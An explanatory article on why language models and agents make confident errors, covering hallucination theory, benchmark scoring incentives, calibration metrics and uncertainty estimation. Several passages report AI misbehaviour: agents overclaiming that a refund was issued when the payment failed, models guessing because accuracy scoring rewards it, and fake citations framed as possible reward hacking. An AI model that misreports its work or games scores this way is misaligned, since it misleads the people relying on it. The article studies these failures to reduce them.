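# Reducing confident errors by AI agents: uncertainty estimation, abstention training and verification

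## What a confident error is and why language models make them

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict the next words in a text by training on a very large body of writing, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, using tools such as search, code or a database. Agents now write software, answer customers and change company records. They also make mistakes, sometimes without expressing any doubt, which leaves people with no reason to check.

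In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop's refund agent that a kettle arrived broken. The model first writes a short plan to find the order, read the refund policy and decide. It then calls a tool, meaning it writes a request in a fixed format, in this case a query to the order database. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the model's input. The model continues, perhaps with another lookup, a question to the customer or a command that pays out money, until it writes a closing message. A run is one complete attempt, including all its steps and tool results.

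Such an agent can fail in four ways that matter here. It may make a false claim, for instance that the law allows sixty days for returns when it allows fourteen. It may cite the shop's policy page for a rule that the page doesn't contain. It may refund the wrong order and carry on as if it were the right one. Or it may overclaim, reporting that it has issued a refund when the payment command failed or was never sent.

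Each of these is a confident error if the agent doesn't express as much doubt as the chance of error warrants. "Hallucination" is narrower and means a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources. A payment to the wrong card isn't a statement, so a count of hallucinations would miss it. An agent can often avoid a confident error by abstaining, which means declining to answer or act because the chance of error is too high.

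### Being wrong and being overconfident

Suppose the refund agent has to guess which of two orders a customer means. If it reports 60% confidence and guesses wrong, it has made a mistake, but it had indicated that an error was fairly likely. If it reports 99% confidence in each of a hundred such guesses and gets only sixty right, it was overconfident in all of them, including the sixty it got right.

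Calibration is agreement between stated probability and actual frequency, so that claims made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is a property of a set of claims, because a single claim is either right or wrong. Forecasts can easily be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

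The same thing can happen with the refund agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that it handles 1,000 requests and gets 100 wrong. If it reports 90% confidence on every request, it is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor with time to check 200 cases would have to pick them at random and would find about 20 of the mistakes. Now suppose another agent also makes 100 mistakes, but reports 98% confidence on 800 cases and 58% on the other 200, and is right at exactly those rates. It is also calibrated, but 84 of its mistakes are in the 200 doubtful cases, so a supervisor who checks those will find all 84. A useful confidence score has to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as be accurate on average.

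A model's accuracy does not determine its calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give two extreme cases in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while a model that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has the worst calibration error possible.

### Why a base model writes falsehoods

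That paper is the *Nature* version of a much-cited theory that three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech first set out in September 2025. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) splits the question by the two stages of building a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers use further examples and rewards to make the base model behave like an assistant.

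For the first stage, they generously assume that the training text contains no falsehoods. It isn't obvious that a model trained on such text would ever produce one. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything clearly wouldn't, nor would one that recites its training documents word for word. But both are bad at predicting new text, and pretraining rewards predicting it well. The theory is about models that do this reasonably well.

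The argument goes through a simpler task, which the paper calls Is-It-Valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. The test-taker has to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every string of text. Count a string as "valid" if its probability is higher than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. With |V| for the number of valid strings, the theorem is:

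error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in a special sense. It takes the responses to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E| and compares their share of the model's own output with their share of real text.

The proof splits the model's mistakes on the test into two kinds. The first are false statements that the model accepts as valid because it gives each a probability above 1/|E|. Each has a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. The second are true statements that the model rejects because it gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability on statements at or below this threshold as real text does. True statements can account for only a little of that total, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest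 must fall on false statements.

For birthdays, the correction term |V|/|E| is only about half a percentage point, because for each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a model got 20% of the test wrong (a hypothetical figure), its rate of falsehoods would be at least 39% minus δ, so producing valid text is in this sense at least as hard as recognising it.

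Pretraining should produce a small δ. If too much or too little of the model's output lay above the line, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training would make that change. A small δ is a weak requirement, though. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all strings has a δ of zero, much like the forecaster with one forecast.

### Facts that appear once

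The theorem reduces the question of why models hallucinate to the question of which statements are hard to classify. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns they can learn. But a model can't work out a stranger's birthday if it hasn't seen it, because there is no pattern to learn.

For arbitrary facts of this kind there is a more concrete bound, which Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had derived earlier in a simpler setting without prompts or abstentions. It rests on an idea of Alan Turing's. To estimate how much of a population a sample has missed, take the share of the sample made up of things that turned up exactly once. If many of the birthdays in the training text appear once, in an obituary perhaps, then many others probably don't appear at all. The share of training examples that are one-off facts is the singleton rate.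 With N training examples, the 2025 theorem holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, we should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact bound is looser for small samples. With δ at zero, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for a hundred million. They also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate near the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible. According to the *Nature* version, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

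Models are notorious for inventing references, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Authors advertise their publications, so most papers and books appear many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, but point out that a lower bound doesn't rule out additional errors. They suggest that a neural network may just be worse than a database at storing titles. Errors in counting letters have a similar explanation, since models process text in chunks of several letters. Errors in the training text, questions unlike anything in it and problems that are too hard to compute also cause mistakes.

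### Why the errors survive post-training

Post-training is meant to remove these falsehoods, and it does remove many. According to the second half of the theory, others remain because of how models are scored. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, unless the grader also deducts points for errors.

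If a model has no information about the birthdays of 1,000 people and guesses a date for each, it will get about three right and make about 997 false statements. It will still rank higher on accuracy than a model that abstains, which makes no false statements but also gets no answers right.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has another language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

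OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model has the higher accuracy even though it made almost three times as many errors. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

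An experiment in the *Nature* paper comes closer to testing the incentive. The researchers had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The published scores imply that GPT-5's errors fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%. Accuracy also fell for all four models, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who chose methods by accuracy would have rejected this one.

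*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during post-training, as another possible cause of confident errors. Reward models learn from human ratings, and human raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one.

### Assumptions and objections

The theorems apply to base models and assume error-free training text and a finite set of plausible strings. The singleton bound also assumes that facts are random and independent, and that each can be written in only one way. The scoring argument assumes a test-taker that only maximizes its score. The analysis classifies every response as right, wrong or an abstention, so a slightly wrong date counts the same as a dangerous dose. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical"; the *Nature*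 version added experiments.

Hallucination is avoidable under the theory. Its own example is a system that combines a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it has a large δ because it says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text. Calibration in the theorem means that the model's output matches its training text, and a good assistant should break that match. The theorem still allows the same assistant to give well-calibrated percentages when someone asks how sure it is. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026), which uses the theory of what computers can decide, concludes that allowing abstention replaces an impossibility with a trade-off against coverage, the share of cases the system answers.

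Some critics question the definitions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a "fact" is anything the source of the training documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version mostly avoids this problem because it assumes that strings are already divided into valid ones and errors, so a true statement can count as valid even if no training document would contain it.

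It is harder to tell whether a model invents a reference because it lacks the fact or because training rewarded it for never declining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically. Its design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model's ability to retrieve a fact is about equally poor in both cases, but the honest response differs. The paper presents this comparison as a complement to the theory of Kalai and colleagues.

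A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, covers only the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper but makes two good points. First, a grader who can't spot a plausible falsehood will reward it even when the model could have done better, which is a separate problem from the model's own uncertainty. Second, the leading models now hallucinate less even though their benchmark scores have kept rising, which is hard to explain if benchmark scores drive hallucination. The post also repeats the paper's opening example, a request for Kalai's birthday. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both answered that they didn't know it. DeepSeek's default model gave three wrong dates, then answered that it didn't know once the prompt offered that option.

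Kalai and colleagues have a partial answer. They agree that many techniques have substantially reduced hallucination rates, but argue that accuracy scores still make those techniques harder to adopt. This seems right, but it means that the scoring argument describes a pressure developers can resist with some difficulty, and doesn't let us predict how often any particular model will hallucinate.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentator's review, raises the objection that matters most for agents, which is that even a model with every incentive to admit ignorance has to detect that ignorance first. The review's example alters an old riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "he is my son". In the original, the father has died and the surgeon is the mother. In the altered version, the mother has died, so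 the surgeon is the father, but models still produced answers such as a second mother. OpenAI argues that knowing one's limits can be easier than being accurate. A small model that knows no Māori, for example, can decline a question in Māori, but that is a gap the model can detect. The altered riddle closely resembles the familiar one, and better scoring alone won't make a model notice the difference.

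### What agents add

Looking things up often helps an agent avoid errors, but Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing decisive. The same incentive exists for agents that write software. SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real programming problems, gives a score of zero to both a broken patch and an honest "I couldn't fix this."

Training on outcomes may extend the habit to tool use. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, teaches it to always commit to something if declining earns no reward. The paper cites Yin, who found that training on school mathematics problems made models hallucinate more about tools, and Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training for reasoning cut abstention by 24% on average. That average covers only two pairs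 of models, and the idea that both results have the same cause is the paper's interpretation.

Agents also face kinds of uncertainty that a question-answering model mostly doesn't. A tool result can be out of date or wrong. If the refund agent reads last night's copy of the order database, it won't find the kettle that the customer returned this morning, and its decision to refuse the refund will follow from what it read. A model computes every probability conditional on the text it has been given, so it can be very sure of a conclusion based on an outdated record.

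Requests can be ambiguous. "Refund the second one" might mean the second item in an order or the second order. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones but means landlines. They leave such cases out of their theory because nobody can judge the answer from the prompt and response alone. An agent handling the refund could ask the customer which one they meant, since more knowledge wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

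An agent's earlier mistakes can also lead to confident errors. Suppose two customers share a name and the agent opens the wrong account. Each later lookup returns accurate data about the wrong person, and because the records agree with one another, the mistake looks well supported. Small chances of error also add up over a long run. Finally, the result of an agent's action may be unclear. If a payment command times out, the money may or may not have moved, so an agent that then reports success is guessing.

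Developers can estimate the agent's uncertainty to identify doubtful cases before it answers or acts. They can train the model to abstain when its chance of being right is too low. They can also verify claims and actions using something outside the step that produced them, such as a source, a test or a fresh database query.

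## Measuring how often an agent is confidently wrong

Knowing whether any of these methods helped requires knowing how often the agent was wrong beforehand. The work therefore starts with a baseline measurement of the current agent on the tasks it actually gets.

### Taking a baseline

A team measuring how often its refund agent is confidently wrong should draw requests at random from its logs. Complaints are easier to collect, but few customers complain about a refund they weren't owed. If some cases are rare and expensive, the team can sample more of them, then weight them by their true share of requests when it computes the overall rate.

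The next step is to label the outcome of each run. The label should come from the order database and the payment record, because the agent's closing message may be wrong. Three labels cover most runs: correct, wrong and abstained, which includes every request the agent handed to a person. It helps to decide in advance how to label partial successes, such as a refund on the right order for the wrong amount. Two people should independently label some of the same runs. If they disagree on one run in ten, a measured error rate of 10% isn't very reliable.

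For each run, the team also records a confidence score, which is an estimate of how likely the run is to be correct. If the agent doesn't produce one, the team can at least note whether the agent expressed any doubt in its closing message. Without a score or this note, the team can count errors but can't tell which ones were confident.

Suppose the team labels 200 runs and finds 164 correct, 20 wrong and 16 abstained. Coverage is 92%. The agent got 10% of all requests wrong, and its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it did answer, is 20 out of 184, or about 11%. A standard 95% interval around the 10% extends from about 7% to 15%. If the team then changed the prompt and found 14 errors in another 200 runs, it couldn't tell whether the change had helped or the difference was due to chance. Even 100 runs with no errors are compatible with a true error rate of 3%.

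Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Running each request several times shows how often this happens, but runs of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so repeats add less information about the error rate than new requests would. If a team runs 200 requests five times each and the correlation between runs of the same request is 0.5, the 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 333 independent ones. A simple way to account for this is to compute one error rate per request and then a confidence interval across the 200 requests. The team should also record the model version, the prompt, the tools and the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

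### Scoring the confidence

Now suppose the refund agent answers all 1,000 requests, gets 100 wrong, and gives each answer one of three confidence levels. These figures are also invented.

| Stated confidence | Requests | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 582 | 18 | 97% |
| 90% | 300 | 255 | 45 | 85% |
| 70% | 100 | 63 | 37 | 63% |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To compute it, sort the N runs into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin, and weight it by n, the number of runs in the bin:

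ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share right − average confidence|

In this example, the agent's confidence is off by an average of 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used a variant that squares the gaps before averaging them.

An agent that gave 90% for every request would have an ECE of zero, for the same reason as the rain forecaster with one forecast. The result also depends on the bins. In wide bins, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out, while narrow bins contain so few runs that even a perfectly calibrated agent appears to have a calibration error. In the top row, where nobody would think to check the runs, the gap looks tiny even though errors are three times as common as the agent's 99% implies.

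The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. The data in the table give a score of 0.0805, against 0.09 for the agent that always reports 90%, so the three levels add only a little information. The score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a poor score could come from either. It also depends heavily on how easy the tasks are. An agent that is right 99% of the time and always reports 99% scores about 0.01, even though it can't identify any of its mistakes.

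AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures separation alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right run has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(p of right run > p of wrong run) + ½ × P(the two are equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 90,000 pairs of one right and one wrong run, and its AUROC is 0.77. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels. If the agent had reported 60%, 50% and 40% instead of 99%, 90% and 70%, its AUROC would be the same, but its confidence levels would be badly misleading.

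The curve of selective risk against coverage is closest to the decision that a team actually has to make. For each possible threshold t:

coverage = runs with p ≥ t / all runs

selective risk = wrong runs with p ≥ t / runs with p ≥ t

If the refund agent acts only at 99% confidence, it covers 60% of requests with a 3% error rate. If it also acts at 90% confidence, it covers 90% of requests with a 7% error rate, and if it acts on every request, the error rate is 10%. Plotting error rate against coverage gives a curve that counts every error the same, so a $5 mistake weighs as much as a $500 one. At low coverage, the error rate may be based on very few runs. Two agents' curves can also cross, so that neither agent is better at every level of coverage.

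All four measures treat a run as one prediction with one outcome. An agent's confidence can also change during a run, and tracking those changes requires further measurements.

### AA-Omniscience

People choosing between models mostly have to rely on public benchmarks. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is one of the few that deduct points for wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The answers are short, usually a name, a date or a number.

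The model answers from memory, without tools. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per ton. An answer of 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

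With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstained, the two main measures are:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. It's easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. A model that gets 68% of questions right and has a hallucination rate of 70% gives wrong answers to about 22% of all questions (70% of the 32% it misses). A more cautious model that gets 50% right and has a rate of 4% gives wrong answers to only 2%.

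The bold model makes eleven times as many errors as the cautious one, but their net scores are almost equal, at about 46 and 48, because each wrong answer cancels one right answer. That weighting may be fair for a quiz. If a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, a tenfold penalty would give −156 for the bold model and +30 for the cautious one.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and revised faulty ones. The newest figures for this version are on three Artificial Analysis pages. The leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists the lowest rates. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra, and the October post on the release of Gemini 4 Carbon covers Claude Opus 5.5 and Carbon at high effort.

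| Model | Effort setting | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 17 November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | maximum | leaderboard, late 2026 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | late October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | late October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | leaderboard, late 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | leaderboard, late 2026 | 4% |

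The Fable figure is calculated from its accuracy of 79% and its net score of 67, both the highest on the leaderboard. The difference between them shows that Fable answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, out of the 21% it didn't get right. Because the published scores are rounded, the Fable figure could be anywhere between 51% and 63%. GPT-6.2 Astra has a lower accuracy than Fable, so it must also have been wrong on at least 12% of all questions. The two Gemini settings with a 4% rate must have answered less than 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever their accuracy.

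Carbon's rate was nearly three times as high at high effort as at medium, so a rate is hard to interpret without its effort setting. The benchmark version also matters. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The questions changed between then and November, so the 59% measured in November doesn't show that OpenAI's models had become worse at admitting ignorance.

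### Abstaining on everything

A model that declined every question would have a net score of 0 and a hallucination rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that such a model would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested, because only three scored above zero. The tested model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

With the leader's net score now at 67, a model that never answers would no longer rank near the top on that measure, but it would still have the lowest possible hallucination rate. Very small models already do well on hallucination rate. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, with roughly a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). This means it gave a wrong answer to only one in a hundred of the questions it didn't get right.

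Artificial Analysis weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5% in its overall model ranking. A model that never answered would therefore lose the 10% for accuracy. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since a widely used ranking now rewards models for not guessing, although it still rewards knowledge twice as much.

An agent can lower its error rate by abstaining more often, so a team measuring its own baseline can guard against this by always reporting coverage next to the error rate. The team can also test for needless abstentions by including requests that the agent should certainly be able to handle. Benchmarks such as AbstentionBench add questions that a model should decline.

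### One model, three published rates

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a blog post that included its hallucination rate on an internal test. The *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post, which listed Astra's rate as 4.2% in the early afternoon, 2% by 5:20 p.m. and 4.2% again by the following evening. The listed rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. The post therefore put Astra's rate 66% below Sol's at some times and 79% below it at others.

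OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the saved version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate for the model users get. This may well be true, and some of the other changes to the post favoured Anthropic's models. But noise of a few points is about as large as a rate of 4.2%.

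Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the technical document published with the model doesn't give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can judge how much the change means. With 500 items, the 95% interval would be about 3% to 6% for the higher figure and about 1% to 4% for the lower one, so chance could explain the difference. With 10,000 items, chance couldn't explain it, so OpenAI must have changed the set-up or the grading. Both models also returned to exactly their earlier figures, which suggests that OpenAI restored the old results instead of running the test a third time.

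The post said its scores were the highest at any effort setting. If hallucination rates vary with effort as much as Carbon's do, picking the best setting can make a large difference. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who wasn't surprised by the revisions, said companies should report what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score.

Artificial Analysis published its 51% for Astra the same week, down from 92% for Sol. This is compatible with OpenAI's 4.2% because the questions were different and Artificial Analysis's rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right. Comparing OpenAI's 4.2% with the 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't show which model is more reliable.

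### Asking the same question again

An average over many questions doesn't show whether a model fails on the same ones each time. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on several models, and the net score barely changed, so they publish results from a single run. That is reasonable for a ranking, but individual answers may still change between runs if the gains and losses cancel out.

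*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, but their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. According to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

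Part of such a drop comes from requiring every try to be right. If each try is independent, a model that is right 97% of the time will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. If it instead always fails on the same 3% of questions, it will still score 97% however many times each question is repeated. A team taking a baseline can therefore repeat questions to find answers that change, but this won't reveal mistakes that the model makes every time.

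The scores probably overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if a failure would look absurd and at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They measured whether answers were right, but not whether the models expressed doubt.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were accurate, and only a handful of cases were clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Other errors came from missing caveats, such as when chatbots presented old figures as current or gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Twenty-two questions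 are too few for a reliable error rate, but daily repeats can pick up changes that a one-day test would miss, which is a good reason to spread a baseline over several weeks.

### From closed-book questions to agents with tools

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can answer from memory, whereas the refund agent can query the order database to find out when a kettle was delivered. A model that guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer from memory may guess much less once it can search. But a model that guesses on 4% of them could still open the wrong customer's account and pay out money based on what it finds there.

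In its launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis argues that memory matters to an agent, using the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools). A model that doesn't know what MCP stands for might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing relevant. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models with little knowledge may suit work with tools, since a model that recognises a gap can look the answer up. This is plausible, but a test without tools can't confirm it.

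Some benchmarks come closer by grading the work an agent delivers. In the version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, agents carry out 120 private legal tasks, and graders compare each document with its sources. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of multi-step office tasks, grades the final state of the databases, so an agent can't pass by reporting a change it never made. HalluHard and OverclaimBench focus on unsupported claims and false reports of work. But none of these benchmarks contains the shop's own orders, customers or refund policy, so the team would still need to label its 200 runs.

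## Estimating uncertainty in a single answer

Measuring calibration requires a confidence score for each answer, and language models don't normally supply one. A team can ask the model how sure it is, read the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer, sample several answers and see whether they agree, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity. Researchers developed these methods for single answers, such as a date or a paragraph. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) found in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* that the methods transfer unevenly to whole agent runs.

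### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model in the prompt for the probability, from 0 to 100, that its answer is correct. This works with any model and adds a few words to the prompt. Kadavath et al. (2022) and Lin et al. (2022) showed that models could produce calibrated confidence estimates under the right prompt, but many later studies found models overconfident.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some were spatial puzzles or calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something only an eyewitness could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guesses at random among the four options and always reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview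 did best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, about the same as a model that assigned 100% probability to every answer and was wrong on 37% of questions. Nearly all its stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

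A model's stated confidence is often uninformative because it is nearly always high. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Stated confidence may also depend more on the prompt than on what the model knows. The ConfidenceBench prompt defined 25 as a random guess, and on the unknowable questions models usually reported 25% even though they guessed right more often than that.

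If the provider reveals token probabilities, a team can get a finer score from the same question. A token is the chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that a model writes at each step. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts the model's confidence with "0." and reads the probability P(d) of each possible next digit d:

confidence = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

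Suppose the model would write 9 with probability 0.6, and 8 and 5 with probability 0.2 each. Its most likely stated confidence is 0.9, but the formula gives 0.85 because it includes the other digits the model might have written. This score had an AUROC of 0.84 on questions like those in the training set, and 0.88 after the researchers trained the model to state its confidence more accurately.

### Reading token probabilities

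Token probabilities also provide a score for the answer itself. If the tokens of an answer have probabilities p₁ to p_L, the two standard scores are:

sequence probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

length-normalized probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

A third score, token entropy, measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible tokens at each position. All three scores require almost no extra computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway, but many commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities. Post-training can also distort them, so a model may put almost all its probability on one answer without being more likely to be right.

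These scores measure how predictable the wording is as well as how likely the claim is to be true. "It came on Monday" and "The kettle was delivered on Monday" make the same claim, but the model splits probability between them, so the score for either one understates how certain the model is of the claim.

Sequence probabilities also depend on length. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.77 and a fifty-token answer 0.08, even though the extra tokens may only make the answer more polite. Length-normalizing gives both answers 0.95, but it can hide serious uncertainty about an important token. Suppose the model gives the digit that decides the refund amount a probability of only 0.3 and every other token 0.99. The normalized score is 0.78 if the answer has five tokens and 0.97 if it has fifty, although the model is equally unsure of the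 amount.

Normalizing the confidence score by length doesn't reliably improve it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports results for two small models on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Averaging over tokens instead of summing reduced the Brier score (lower is better) from 0.58 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, but raised it from 0.23 to 0.27 for Phi-2.

Answer length can also make a score look better than it is. If complicated requests produce longer answers and more mistakes, sequence probability will seem to predict mistakes when it is mostly measuring length. A team can check this by computing the AUROC of length alone, or by comparing right and wrong answers of similar length. Where possible, it should score only the tokens that matter, such as those in an amount or order number.

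P(True) avoids much of the problem with wording. The team shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability that the next token is "True". Models have several tokens for the same word, such as "True" with and without a leading space, so teams usually add up the probabilities of the variants. If these total 0.72 for "True" and 0.18 for "False", dividing 0.72 by their sum of 0.90 gives a P(True) of 0.80. The method adds one short call to the model.

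For Phi-2, P(True) reduced the expected calibration error from 0.13 to between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on the prompt, but for the DeepSeek model only from 0.38 to between 0.32 and 0.34. A model checking its own answer still lacks any facts it lacked when writing it, and may also be biased towards the answer because it is its own.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

When a model doesn't know something, it often gives a different answer each time it is asked. A team can therefore ask the same question several times, with random sampling on, and measure how much the answers agree. This doesn't require access to token probabilities. Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting over repeated answers in 2023 to improve accuracy, and others then began to use the size of the majority as a confidence score.

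Comparing answers word for word would overstate the disagreement, because "14 days" and "two weeks" mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with semantic entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method further in *Nature* in 2024.

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a kettle, and the team samples ten answers from the refund agent's model. (These figures are invented.) Another model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. Six answers turn out to mean 14 days, three mean 30 days and one means 60 days. With p as the share of answers in each group:

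semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, since they form one group with a share of 1, and 2.30 nats if all ten differ in meaning. A team with access to token probabilities can weight each answer by its probability instead of counting every answer equally.

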